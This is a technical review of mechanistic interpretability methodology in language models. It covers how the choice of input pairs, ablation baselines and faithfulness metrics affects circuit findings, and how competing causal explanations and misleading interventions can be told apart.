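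The transfer test can detect a clear difference in mechanism, and it found none between word-frequency bands. It could still have missed a subtle one, because the authors estimate that it reliably detects a circuit's advantage on its own band only when that advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Their circuits also include or exclude each edge at all word positions at once, so the test could not show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

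They also swapped the whole residual stream at the final word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the best results came from late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the activations may already contain the answer, so the swap is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it.

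Finding the same component in two cases also doesn't prove that the computation is the same. Makou and colleagues cite work in which a name mover head kept its general role across sentence templates but carried different internal signals. Comparing lists of components is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether two computations are the same or different.

### How a pair of inputs fixes which variable is under test

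The swap that used Alice and Tom could distinguish a position from a name because the two hypotheses predicted different answers. Mueller and colleagues chose input pairs of this kind for the MIB benchmark, and fixed the pairings so that different methods are tested on the same pairs.

One of their tasks is a multiple-choice question. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the right answer is D. The source prompt labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is Q, the second. If the activations under test carry the answer's position, moving them from source to base should make the model answer B, the second option in the base prompt. If they carry the letter itself, the model should answer Q. If the source prompt had also used the letters A to D, both descriptions would have predicted B.

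Some input pairs also make the test too easy to pass. In about half of random pairs of sums, the "carry the one" variable has the same value in both sums. Swapping it should then change nothing, so an activation with no effect on the answer would pass on those pairs. Mueller and colleagues therefore built half of the pairs so that only the first sum carries, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. If the swap transfers the variable, the answer to the first sum should change from 92 to 82.

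The choice of prompt pairs can determine the result of a causal test, as in this example from indirect object identification. Suppose the later layers use some activation to determine which name to avoid. One hypothesis is that the activation encodes the first name in the sentence, and the other is that it encodes the subject. The base prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the normal answer is Mary.

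In the first 100 pairs, each source is a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary bought flowers for", where Mary is both the first name and the subject. Both hypotheses predict that the swap will make the later layers suppress Mary, so the network will output John. If it does so every time, both hypotheses score 100%.

We now add 100 pairs with sources like "When John and Mary went to the park, Mary bought flowers for", where the first name is John but the subject is Mary. The "first name" hypothesis predicts that the network will avoid John and answer Mary, while the "subject" hypothesis predicts John. Suppose the network does what the "subject" hypothesis predicts each time.

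| Hypothesis | First 100 pairs | Second 100 pairs | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation carries the first name | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The activation carries the subject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network is the same in both tests. The first set tested whether the activation carries something that fits both descriptions, and the second tested which of the two it is. The 50% score is misleading as a summary because it depends on how many pairs of each kind the analyst included. With only 10 of the second kind, "first name" would score 100 out of 110, or 91%, and would pass a 0.9 threshold. The score on the pairs where the hypotheses disagree is more informative.

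A perfect score for "subject" also wouldn't rule out "the most recent name". The subject is the last name mentioned in all of these sentences, so both hypotheses would score 100%. To tell them apart, an analyst would need sentences that mention another person after the subject.

A narrow set of inputs can let a wrong description pass a causal test, but researchers can correct this by adding inputs on which it would fail. The description that survives usually applies more widely than the one it replaces, just as "part of an adder" applies to more programs than "necessary for Donkey Kong". This answers part of the objection that causal tests are merely relative to the inputs.

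### Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Heads and MLP blocks may serve many tasks simply because they are large. A sparse autoencoder provides smaller units. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers treat each direction as a proposed feature. If these features were the network's own units, one might expect each to do the same thing wherever it was active.

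In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent each feature's effects are across contexts. They used three types of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how the logits changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in a common direction.

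One study compared value-like and pointer-like features. Value-like features are tied to stored information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features are tied to an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. Of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the type of autoencoder, 14% to 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

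The pointer-like group contained 239 selections across four tasks and the three autoencoders. The method could assign a pattern to only 80 of them. Of these, 74 had diffuse effects and three had a single consistent direction. Yet the model's performance clearly depended on such features. In a task where the model had to apply labels defined in the prompt, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

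This is strong evidence against describing a feature by a fixed effect on the output, but much weaker evidence that a feature's role changes with context. A feature that helps to copy words should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits should vary even when its role stays the same. Hoang and colleagues offer the same explanation. To test for a stable role, they would have to predict the effect in each context from a description such as "copies the word after the earlier match", and check the prediction. Their method only tests whether the effects have a common shape. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and the method could not classify most of the features.

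Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and found that the features behaved much like neurons. Feature circuits were specific to their tasks, but on average only 17.3% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons.

On indirect object identification, they removed 256 features that appeared in at least half of the example circuits, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed the top 10% of features for each example separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. That may be right, but the sets for individual examples contained over 1,000 features each, so their larger size could explain some of the difference.

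If the conclusion holds, different features fill the role "selects the indirect object" on different inputs. An analyst who requires one feature per role will then find none that passes on the whole task, even though each example depends heavily on some features.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most direct experiment on this question would start with a description of what a component does, written before anyone looks at the new tasks. Comparing circuits across more tasks will not be enough, because how much two circuits overlap does not show whether their components do the same thing.

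One candidate description of a name mover head in GPT-2 small is "copies the name it attends to into the output". This predicts how the head will behave on any text that contains names, including dialogue, lists of authors and news reports. A researcher could sample such passages from the training data and build pairs for which this description and close rivals, such as "copies any word it attends to", predict different effects. They could then check whether swaps have the predicted effects, using other heads from the same layers as a control.

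If the description works about as well on the new passages as on the original sentences, the head has that role throughout the network, or at least over the kinds of text in the sample. If it fails, the researcher may find another description that fits both the sentences and the passages. That description has to work on further passages that were not used to write it. Otherwise it could be a list, such as "copies names in these sentences and closes brackets in code", and a list can be written to fit any set of results.

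If every description of a head that works on one kind of text fails on the next, the relative view is right about that head, and any description of what it does has to name the task. The answer may differ between components. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends mainly to the start of the text may well have one role everywhere, while an MLP block that belongs to all six task circuits may do something different in each. Li and Subramani measured damage across tasks but did not test descriptions of what the parts do. Makou and colleagues tested a known mechanism, but mainly on a single copying task. Combining the two designs would be a practical next step, since swaps on sampled text need descriptions precise enough to be proved wrong but no new methods.

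## How the value put in place of an activation changes the verdict

An experimenter who removes an activation from a running network has to put another value in its place, because the later layers need an input. Li and Subramani replaced components with zeros, while Makou and colleagues used values from a corrupted prompt. Researchers call both procedures ablation, but they remove different information, and a component can matter under one but not the other.

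### Four baselines

Write h(x) for an activation's normal value on input x, and c for the value that replaces it. The four main baselines are:

- zero ablation: c = 0
- mean ablation: c = E[h(x′)], the average of h over a reference set of inputs
- resampling: c = h(x′), where x′ is a random input from the reference set
- optimal ablation: c = c*, the constant that minimises the average of L( M(x), M(x | do(h = c)) ), where L measures how far the ablated output is from the normal one

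Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so this is equivalent to cutting the component out of the model, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Mean ablation replaces the output with a constant, its average over a reference set. This removes information about the current input but preserves whatever the component contributes on every input in the set. For example, if a head always signals that a name should come next, averaging its output over sentences about John and Mary preserves that signal, whereas zero ablation deletes it.

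Resampling also keeps what the reference inputs have in common, but it adds information about a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a Pythia model that had to name an athlete's sport from three possibilities. When they replaced activations throughout the model with means, it was right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. When they used resampled values, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the resampled values carried information about that sport.

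Many researchers resample the activation from a matched prompt that shares most of its words with the original. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this counterfactual ablation and class it as partial, because the replacement value still depends on the original input and may carry useful information about it. The baselines in the list are total because their replacement values don't depend on the original input.

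### An additive example

Suppose that a network outputs y = a + b and the experimenter replaces a with c. The output changes by c − a, whatever b is. The expected squared change is

- mean: E[(E[a] − a)²] = Var(a)
- resampling: E[(a′ − a)²] = 2 Var(a)
- zero: E[(0 − a)²] = Var(a) + E[a]²

Resampling doubles the variance because the old and new values vary independently. Li and Janson show that optimal ablation replaces the activation with its mean when the loss is squared distance and the rest of the network is linear, so here it also gives Var(a).

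| Values of a on the chosen inputs | Mean or optimal | Resampling | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 or 2 with equal chance | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the cutoff for a pass is 1.5 and a is always 2, a passes only under zero ablation. If a is 0 or 2, it passes under zero ablation and resampling but fails under mean ablation. The verdict also depends on the inputs, since the same a fails under resampling on sentences where it never varies and passes on sentences where it does. All of these measurements are correct. An activation that is always 2 adds 2 to every output, but it never helps the network tell one input from another.

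In a non-linear network, even the order of the results can change. Suppose that a is 0 or 2 and the later layers compute |a − 1|. The output is 1 either way, so zero ablation and resampling both correctly show no effect. Mean ablation sets a to 1, a value it never takes, and the output drops to 0. Optimal ablation avoids this problem by setting a to 0 or 2.

### States the network never enters

Every baseline can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Setting an activation to zero does this if the activation stays near 50 on all ordinary text. The mean can fall in a gap between the values that do occur. Resampling inserts a value that the activation takes on some input, but perhaps never alongside the other activations on the current input. For example, if two neurons always agree, resampling one of them can make them disagree. An optimal constant may also be a vector that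 no input produces, although Li and Janson restricted each attention head's constant to directions in which the head can write.

They argue that the problem is nearly unavoidable inside a network. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone creates a combination of values that practically never occurs. They also argue that an unnatural state is not necessarily a fault. The intervention does no harm if the later layers process the new value just as they would have processed the old one. A natural value can also mislead, as the resampled athletes did.

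They distinguish deletion from "spoofing" instead of natural from unnatural. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts information that makes the network treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with what the other components carry. For example, a classifier might see only two inputs, give each its own label with certainty, and rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an experimenter deletes that component's information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from the normal output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Both experiments remove the same information, so the difference between 0.69 and infinity is due to spoofing.

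Training a network with dropout can make zero a safe baseline. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that this doesn't help much with an existing model, because retraining it produces a different one. Dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

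### One circuit, many scores

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* had already compared some ablation methods and metrics. Miller and colleagues studied a larger set of choices. They argue that a researcher has not fully specified an ablation until they have settled six things:

- the granularity, such as whole attention heads, neurons or sparse features
- the type of component, which can be a node (a unit's output to all later units), an edge (its output to one later unit) or a branch (one whole path from input to output)
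- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to replace it
- the direction, which means either corrupting a clean run or restoring clean values in a corrupted one
- the set, which is either the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Their main case is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had measured its faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's behaviour is preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They replaced nodes with means and computed

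faithfulness = 100 × (average logit of "Mary" minus "John" with the ablation) / (the same average without it)

The result was 87%. Miller and colleagues then varied the method while keeping the circuit fixed:

- Resampling gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically reliable for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only at those outside the circuit's specified positions, gave lower scores.
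- Using more sentences to compute the means steadily raised the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.
- Sentences that name the subject first scored higher than those that name the indirect object first.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version with edges and specific positions matches the published description of the circuit most closely, yet its median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the preference for "Mary" is stronger in the ablated model than in the full model. Either something outside the circuit normally weakens this preference, or the ablation has distorted it.

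The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose that the logit difference is normally 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and that ablation changes these to 2 and 3. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 200% and 75%, gives 137.5%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues got a much higher score by averaging percentages. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit does badly on many prompts.

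Results from Makou and colleagues show that these choices have no standard correction. In their largest model, accuracy was 0.12 when they ablated every edge outside the core common to all five word-frequency conditions. It was 0.97 when each component in this core kept all its outgoing edges. Testing edges rather than whole components lowered the score here, whereas it had raised it on indirect object identification.

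### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation

Disputes about GPT-2 small are hard to settle because nobody knows its true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used models made with Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

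The program uses only one attention head, which is in the second layer and has an edge directly from the input. The model uses this edge only for each token's position in the sequence. The third token is third in every text, so resampling from another text replaces the position signal with an identical one. The output doesn't change, so the edge is left out of the circuit. The edge counts as essential under zero ablation, which destroys the signal.

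Earlier researchers had used this model to compare ACDC with two other methods of finding circuits. Their answer key listed the edges that matter under zero ablation, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered the key. Miller and colleagues wrote a new key for resampling and adapted the other two methods to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

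### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, and mean ablation if they want to know how the model produces the right name, given that it will output one.

The compiled model supports this. "The head needs the position signal from this edge" and "nothing the head uses from this edge varies between inputs" are both true and answer different questions, which is how causal claims should work on the relative view. Sometimes a practical aim also settles the choice of replacement value. García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted to extract small models that perform a single task, so they needed replacements they could build in permanently. Zeros and stored averages meet that requirement, but resampling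 doesn't, because it requires a second run of the component they wanted to discard.

But much of the variation in the score for indirect object identification comes from the method of measurement, not the task. Computing a mean from more sentences gives a better estimate of the same quantity, and averaging percentages is another way to summarise the same runs. When mean ablation and resampling use the same reference set, both delete what varies across it and keep what is constant. Their scores still differ, probably because of spoofing or an unnatural state, both of which are effects of the measurement method.

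A researcher who attributes every disagreement between baselines to a difference in the question could never discover that a circuit is wrong. The researcher can reasonably say that two baselines define different tasks if they can name the information that one keeps and the other deletes, such as the position signal. Otherwise, the disagreement is a reason to trust both scores less.

### Optimal ablation as a principled choice

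Li and Janson ask how well a model could have performed on a task without a given component. They require the replacement value to carry no information about the input. If two such values give different results, the worse result can't be due entirely to the missing information, because the better one lacks the same information. They therefore argue that a component's importance should be measured by the smallest loss that any such replacement allows.

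A constant replacement can always reach this minimum. The loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. Zero ablation, mean ablation and independent resampling therefore never give a smaller loss than optimal ablation. The best constant has no formula in practice, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

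"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, one at a time. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the loss. For the median component, the resulting loss was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. The paper attributes the rest of the loss under the older methods to spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads later parts of the model. On this account, most of the loss measured with those methods was an artefact.

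The baseline also affects how good the circuit found by Wang and colleagues looks. With optimal ablation, a search for better circuits of the same size found one with a loss only 29% lower than the published circuit's. With the other baselines, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. An analyst would therefore judge the published circuit close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other baselines.

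In another experiment, Li and Janson looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The usual method adds random noise to the words that name the subject, then restores a few layers to their normal values and measures how much of the right answer's probability is recovered. With noise, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 20% of the probability, and restoring middle layers that seemed unimportant recovered 7%. When an optimal constant replaced the subject, the figures were 43% and 2%. The constant separates the two groups of layers more clearly, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows where the model actually recalls the fact.

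### Where the choice goes

An analyst who picks the constant that minimises the loss still has to choose the loss. Suppose that a is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, and that y = a + b as before. The best constant is the mean, 1, if the loss is the squared change in y, but the median, 0, if the loss is the absolute change. Li and Janson use KL divergence from the model's normal output, and acknowledge that measuring error against the correct answers could lead to very different results. For example, a component that adds random variation to the model's predictions without making them better or worse on average would matter by their measure, but not if error were measured against the correct answers.

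The analyst also chooses the inputs. If a is always 10 on those inputs, the best constant is 10, so the component has no importance.

The verdict also depends on whether the analyst fits one constant for all token positions or a separate constant for each. Li and Janson fitted separate constants, up to the length of the shortest prompt, when they tested single components, but one constant for all positions when they searched for circuits. For X-Proportion, this choice would determine whether the edge from the input is part of the circuit. The edge would be essential with a single constant, which could not reproduce the position signal exactly as separate constants could.

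Calling the remainder "spoofing" also assumes that a component's job is to tell inputs apart. When a is always 2, zero ablation has an effect of 4 and optimal ablation has none. Under Li and Janson's definition, the whole effect of 4 is spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the input. The label is reasonable under that assumption, but the network relies on that 2 to get the right output, so someone who wants to know what the network would do without the component has good reason to count the constant too.

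Optimal ablation improves on the older baselines because it measures a clearly defined quantity and never counts harm that a better constant would have avoided. The baseline follows from other choices, which the analyst can state and defend. If the loss is KL divergence and the inputs come from the training data, the analyst doesn't have to name a behaviour. But the result then measures what the component adds to the network's ability to distinguish between training texts, which is only one meaning of "importance".

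### Which recent results survive a change of baseline

In the appendix to their 2026 study, Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation, averaging over the corrupted prompts for each task, and their conclusions held.

| | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
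| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits of whole components, accuracy drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97. Results for single models were less stable. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the specificity gap for RelP's neuron circuits rose from 18 points to 29.

Part of this stability comes from the design of the necessity measure. It subtracts the damage from ablating random components, so harm that a baseline does whichever components are ablated partly cancels out. The faithfulness score for indirect object identification has no such control. The method used to find the circuits, EAP-IG, probably helped too. It gives a score of exactly zero to any unit whose activation is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, however much that constant value matters. Such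 units are therefore unlikely to enter the circuits, and they are the ones for which zero and mean ablation differ most. Li and Subramani changed the baseline only when testing the circuits, not when finding them, and they didn't try resampling or optimal ablation.

Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that gradient-based scores vary greatly from one input to another. Two EAP-IG circuits may therefore also differ because of the sample of prompts, even if the researcher used the same baseline for both.

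The circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted for copying words are far more sensitive to the replacement value. In their largest model, the circuits had an average accuracy of 0.88 under resampling, about 0.14 under mean ablation and less than 0.004 under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues attribute the very low accuracy under zero ablation to unnatural activations, since zeroing most of a model's edges takes it far from any state it normally enters.

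The low score under mean ablation probably has a different cause. Each prompt has 21 words, and the corrupted version changes only the last five. Because a transformer processes text from left to right, activations at the first 16 positions are identical in both versions, and resampling does not change them. Mean ablation replaces activations at every position. The choice of baseline therefore changes the task. Under resampling, the circuit has to carry only the information that the words at the end repeat those at the beginning, while under mean ablation it has to carry everything specific to the prompt, including the word to copy. ACDC had also selected the edges under resampling, which gives that baseline a further advantage.

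One of the main findings still holds under mean ablation. Edges from one word-frequency band also helped on the other bands, giving 66–96% of the gain they gave on their own band, compared with 81–97% under resampling. Under zero ablation, the three larger models performed too poorly for the comparison to be informative.

Makou and colleagues have weaker support for their claim that the remaining advantage on a circuit's own band was probably a product of resampling. Under resampling, this advantage was small (0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy) but statistically significant in all five models. It was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it nearly vanished under zero ablation. But in the three larger models, the measured advantage was bigger under mean ablation (0.05 to 0.07) than under resampling, even relative to the spread of the results, so the loss of significance is weak evidence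 that the advantage came from resampling.

On their second task, subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues found that one model had an advantage of 0.019 that was significant under resampling but not under the other baselines. They point out that this difference in significance doesn't establish that the baselines disagree. When they compared the baselines directly, no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The same comparison on the copying task would show whether resampling creates the advantage there.

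## Whether further tests can choose between explanations that pass

Suppose an analyst has chosen the behaviour, the inputs and the replacement value, and two different explanations of the network both pass the test. Further evidence may distinguish between them. If no evidence can, the analyst can only choose between them by preference.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Researchers can test every possible circuit only in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and tested all of its circuits. Eighty-five passed, meaning that they still gave every correct answer after the researchers removed the rest of the network.

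They then asked which logic gates each neuron in a passing circuit could stand for, and often found more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the number of its two inputs that are 1. An analyst who counts anything above 0.5 as "true" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets the cutoff at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. They counted an interpretation of a whole circuit only if its gates fitted together from input to output. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, and there were 45,543 in all.

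Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two of them on this network. They found 159 ways to match the formulas' variables to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 passing circuits.

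These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one connection that contributes nothing. The OR and AND labels for a counting neuron are two rough descriptions of the same fact, and they seem to conflict only because the method allows no variable with more than two values. XOR also has just four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so little evidence could rule out any explanation. But two different formulas passed a strict causal test on the same network, even though the search used the neurons directly, without the flexible maps in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

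Such ties are possible because the score compares only outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) used this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* to replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. Their method did about as well on the MIB benchmark as methods that use a full algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Alternatively, researchers could tighten the criteria. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring a causal justification for leaving components out, or combining several criteria, but they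 did not test either idea. They also allow that evidence may never settle the matter, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

### Two paths to one output

A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what tighter criteria can do. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The network therefore outputs X, and either path alone would be enough to produce this output.

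The usual faithfulness test sets every node outside the circuit to 0. If the circuit is {A}, then B becomes 0 and the output is "A or 0", which still equals X, so {A} passes. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because nothing lies outside it. The empty circuit fails whenever X is 1.

A preference for small circuits discards {A, B}, the only circuit that includes both paths, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

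If the experimenter sets one node at a time, a circuit that contains the node predicts the output with the node at its new value, while one that omits the node predicts no change because it holds that node at 0.

| Input | Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
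| X = 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0. When X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because B carries the signal, but {A} predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every row.

So evidence distinguished between the explanations when simplicity could not. More tests of this kind can only help, since passing later tests doesn't undo an explanation's earlier failure. But the kind of test matters, because an experimenter who only removed one node at a time would see no change in the output and might conclude that neither node mattered.

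Every row of the table also puts the network in a state where A and B disagree, which no input produces. Any intervention that separates {A} from {B} has to do this, so an analyst who refuses to draw conclusions from unnatural states cannot choose between them. In a large network, the analyst would also have to find the interventions that separate the competing explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open how to do so.

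### When a swap works through an idle path

Unnatural states can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

- h1 = x, but it has no connection to the output
- h2 = 0 on every input, but it would affect the output if it changed
- h3 = x, and it carries the signal

The output is 2 × h2 + h3. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping h3 gives an output of 5, as expected.

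Suppose the analyst instead swaps the direction that points equally along h1 and h2. This sets h1 + h2 to its source value, 5, and keeps h1 − h2 at its base value, 1. The new values are h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, but only by activating a neuron that is inactive on every ordinary input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look in the layer 8 MLP block for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. According to Wang and colleagues, this block has little to do with the task. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after a swap. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average.

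| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP block's output. In the residual-stream direction, it is the part that the name mover heads do not read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction kept almost all of its effect without that part. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual-stream direction as a faithful representation of name position and the MLP direction as an illusion.

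*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that such a swap shows something about how the network's representations work, and that the check used to expose the swap would also reject good explanations. The paper applies the check to h3 in the toy network. By the check's definition, the part of h3 connected to the output is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears.

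This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues mistakenly expected rescaling to increase the loss. But the misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because a network with a single output number has only one connected direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. GPT-2 small is a better test because the output of its MLP block has 768 dimensions.

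Wu and colleagues also think that there was little to explain in GPT-2 small. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that the preference measure can fall by about half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

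Another result from Wu and colleagues supports that argument. The attention heads of layer 8 together scored about 48% for name position, but each head scored 0% on its own. A component may therefore play a real part even if its individual score is low. Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may simply return the source's answer and do nothing more general.

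The two groups agree on where GPT-2 small stores the position. Wu and colleagues got 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what makes a description of the network correct. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction carry the signal. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of the residual stream. Calling the path through the MLP block idle requires treating the two as separate. This is reasonable because the architecture separates them, but the swap alone doesn't justify it.

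As with steering vectors, a successful swap shows that what was swapped can control the model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses it. The check on the disconnected part provides some evidence about whether it does.

### Detecting the wrong path

Methods other than distributed alignment search also have this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods push activations outside their natural distribution, as ablations can. They call such a departure harmless if later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. A departure that is harmless to a claim about the output can still be harmful to a claim about an intermediate layer.

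In a real network, nobody knows which successful swaps are pernicious. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. If a swap gave the expected answer with the pathways on and a different one with them off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

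They scored several detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Two of the detectors were standard measures of how far the swapped activation lies from natural ones. On a task where the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", these two scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism swaps tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

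Their own detector repeats the swap while keeping each neuron downstream of the swap within the range it shows in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases, but only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

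Distributed alignment search readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with easily detectable pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. Adding a penalty for unusual later activity reduced that share in GPT-2 small from nearly all to under 5%.

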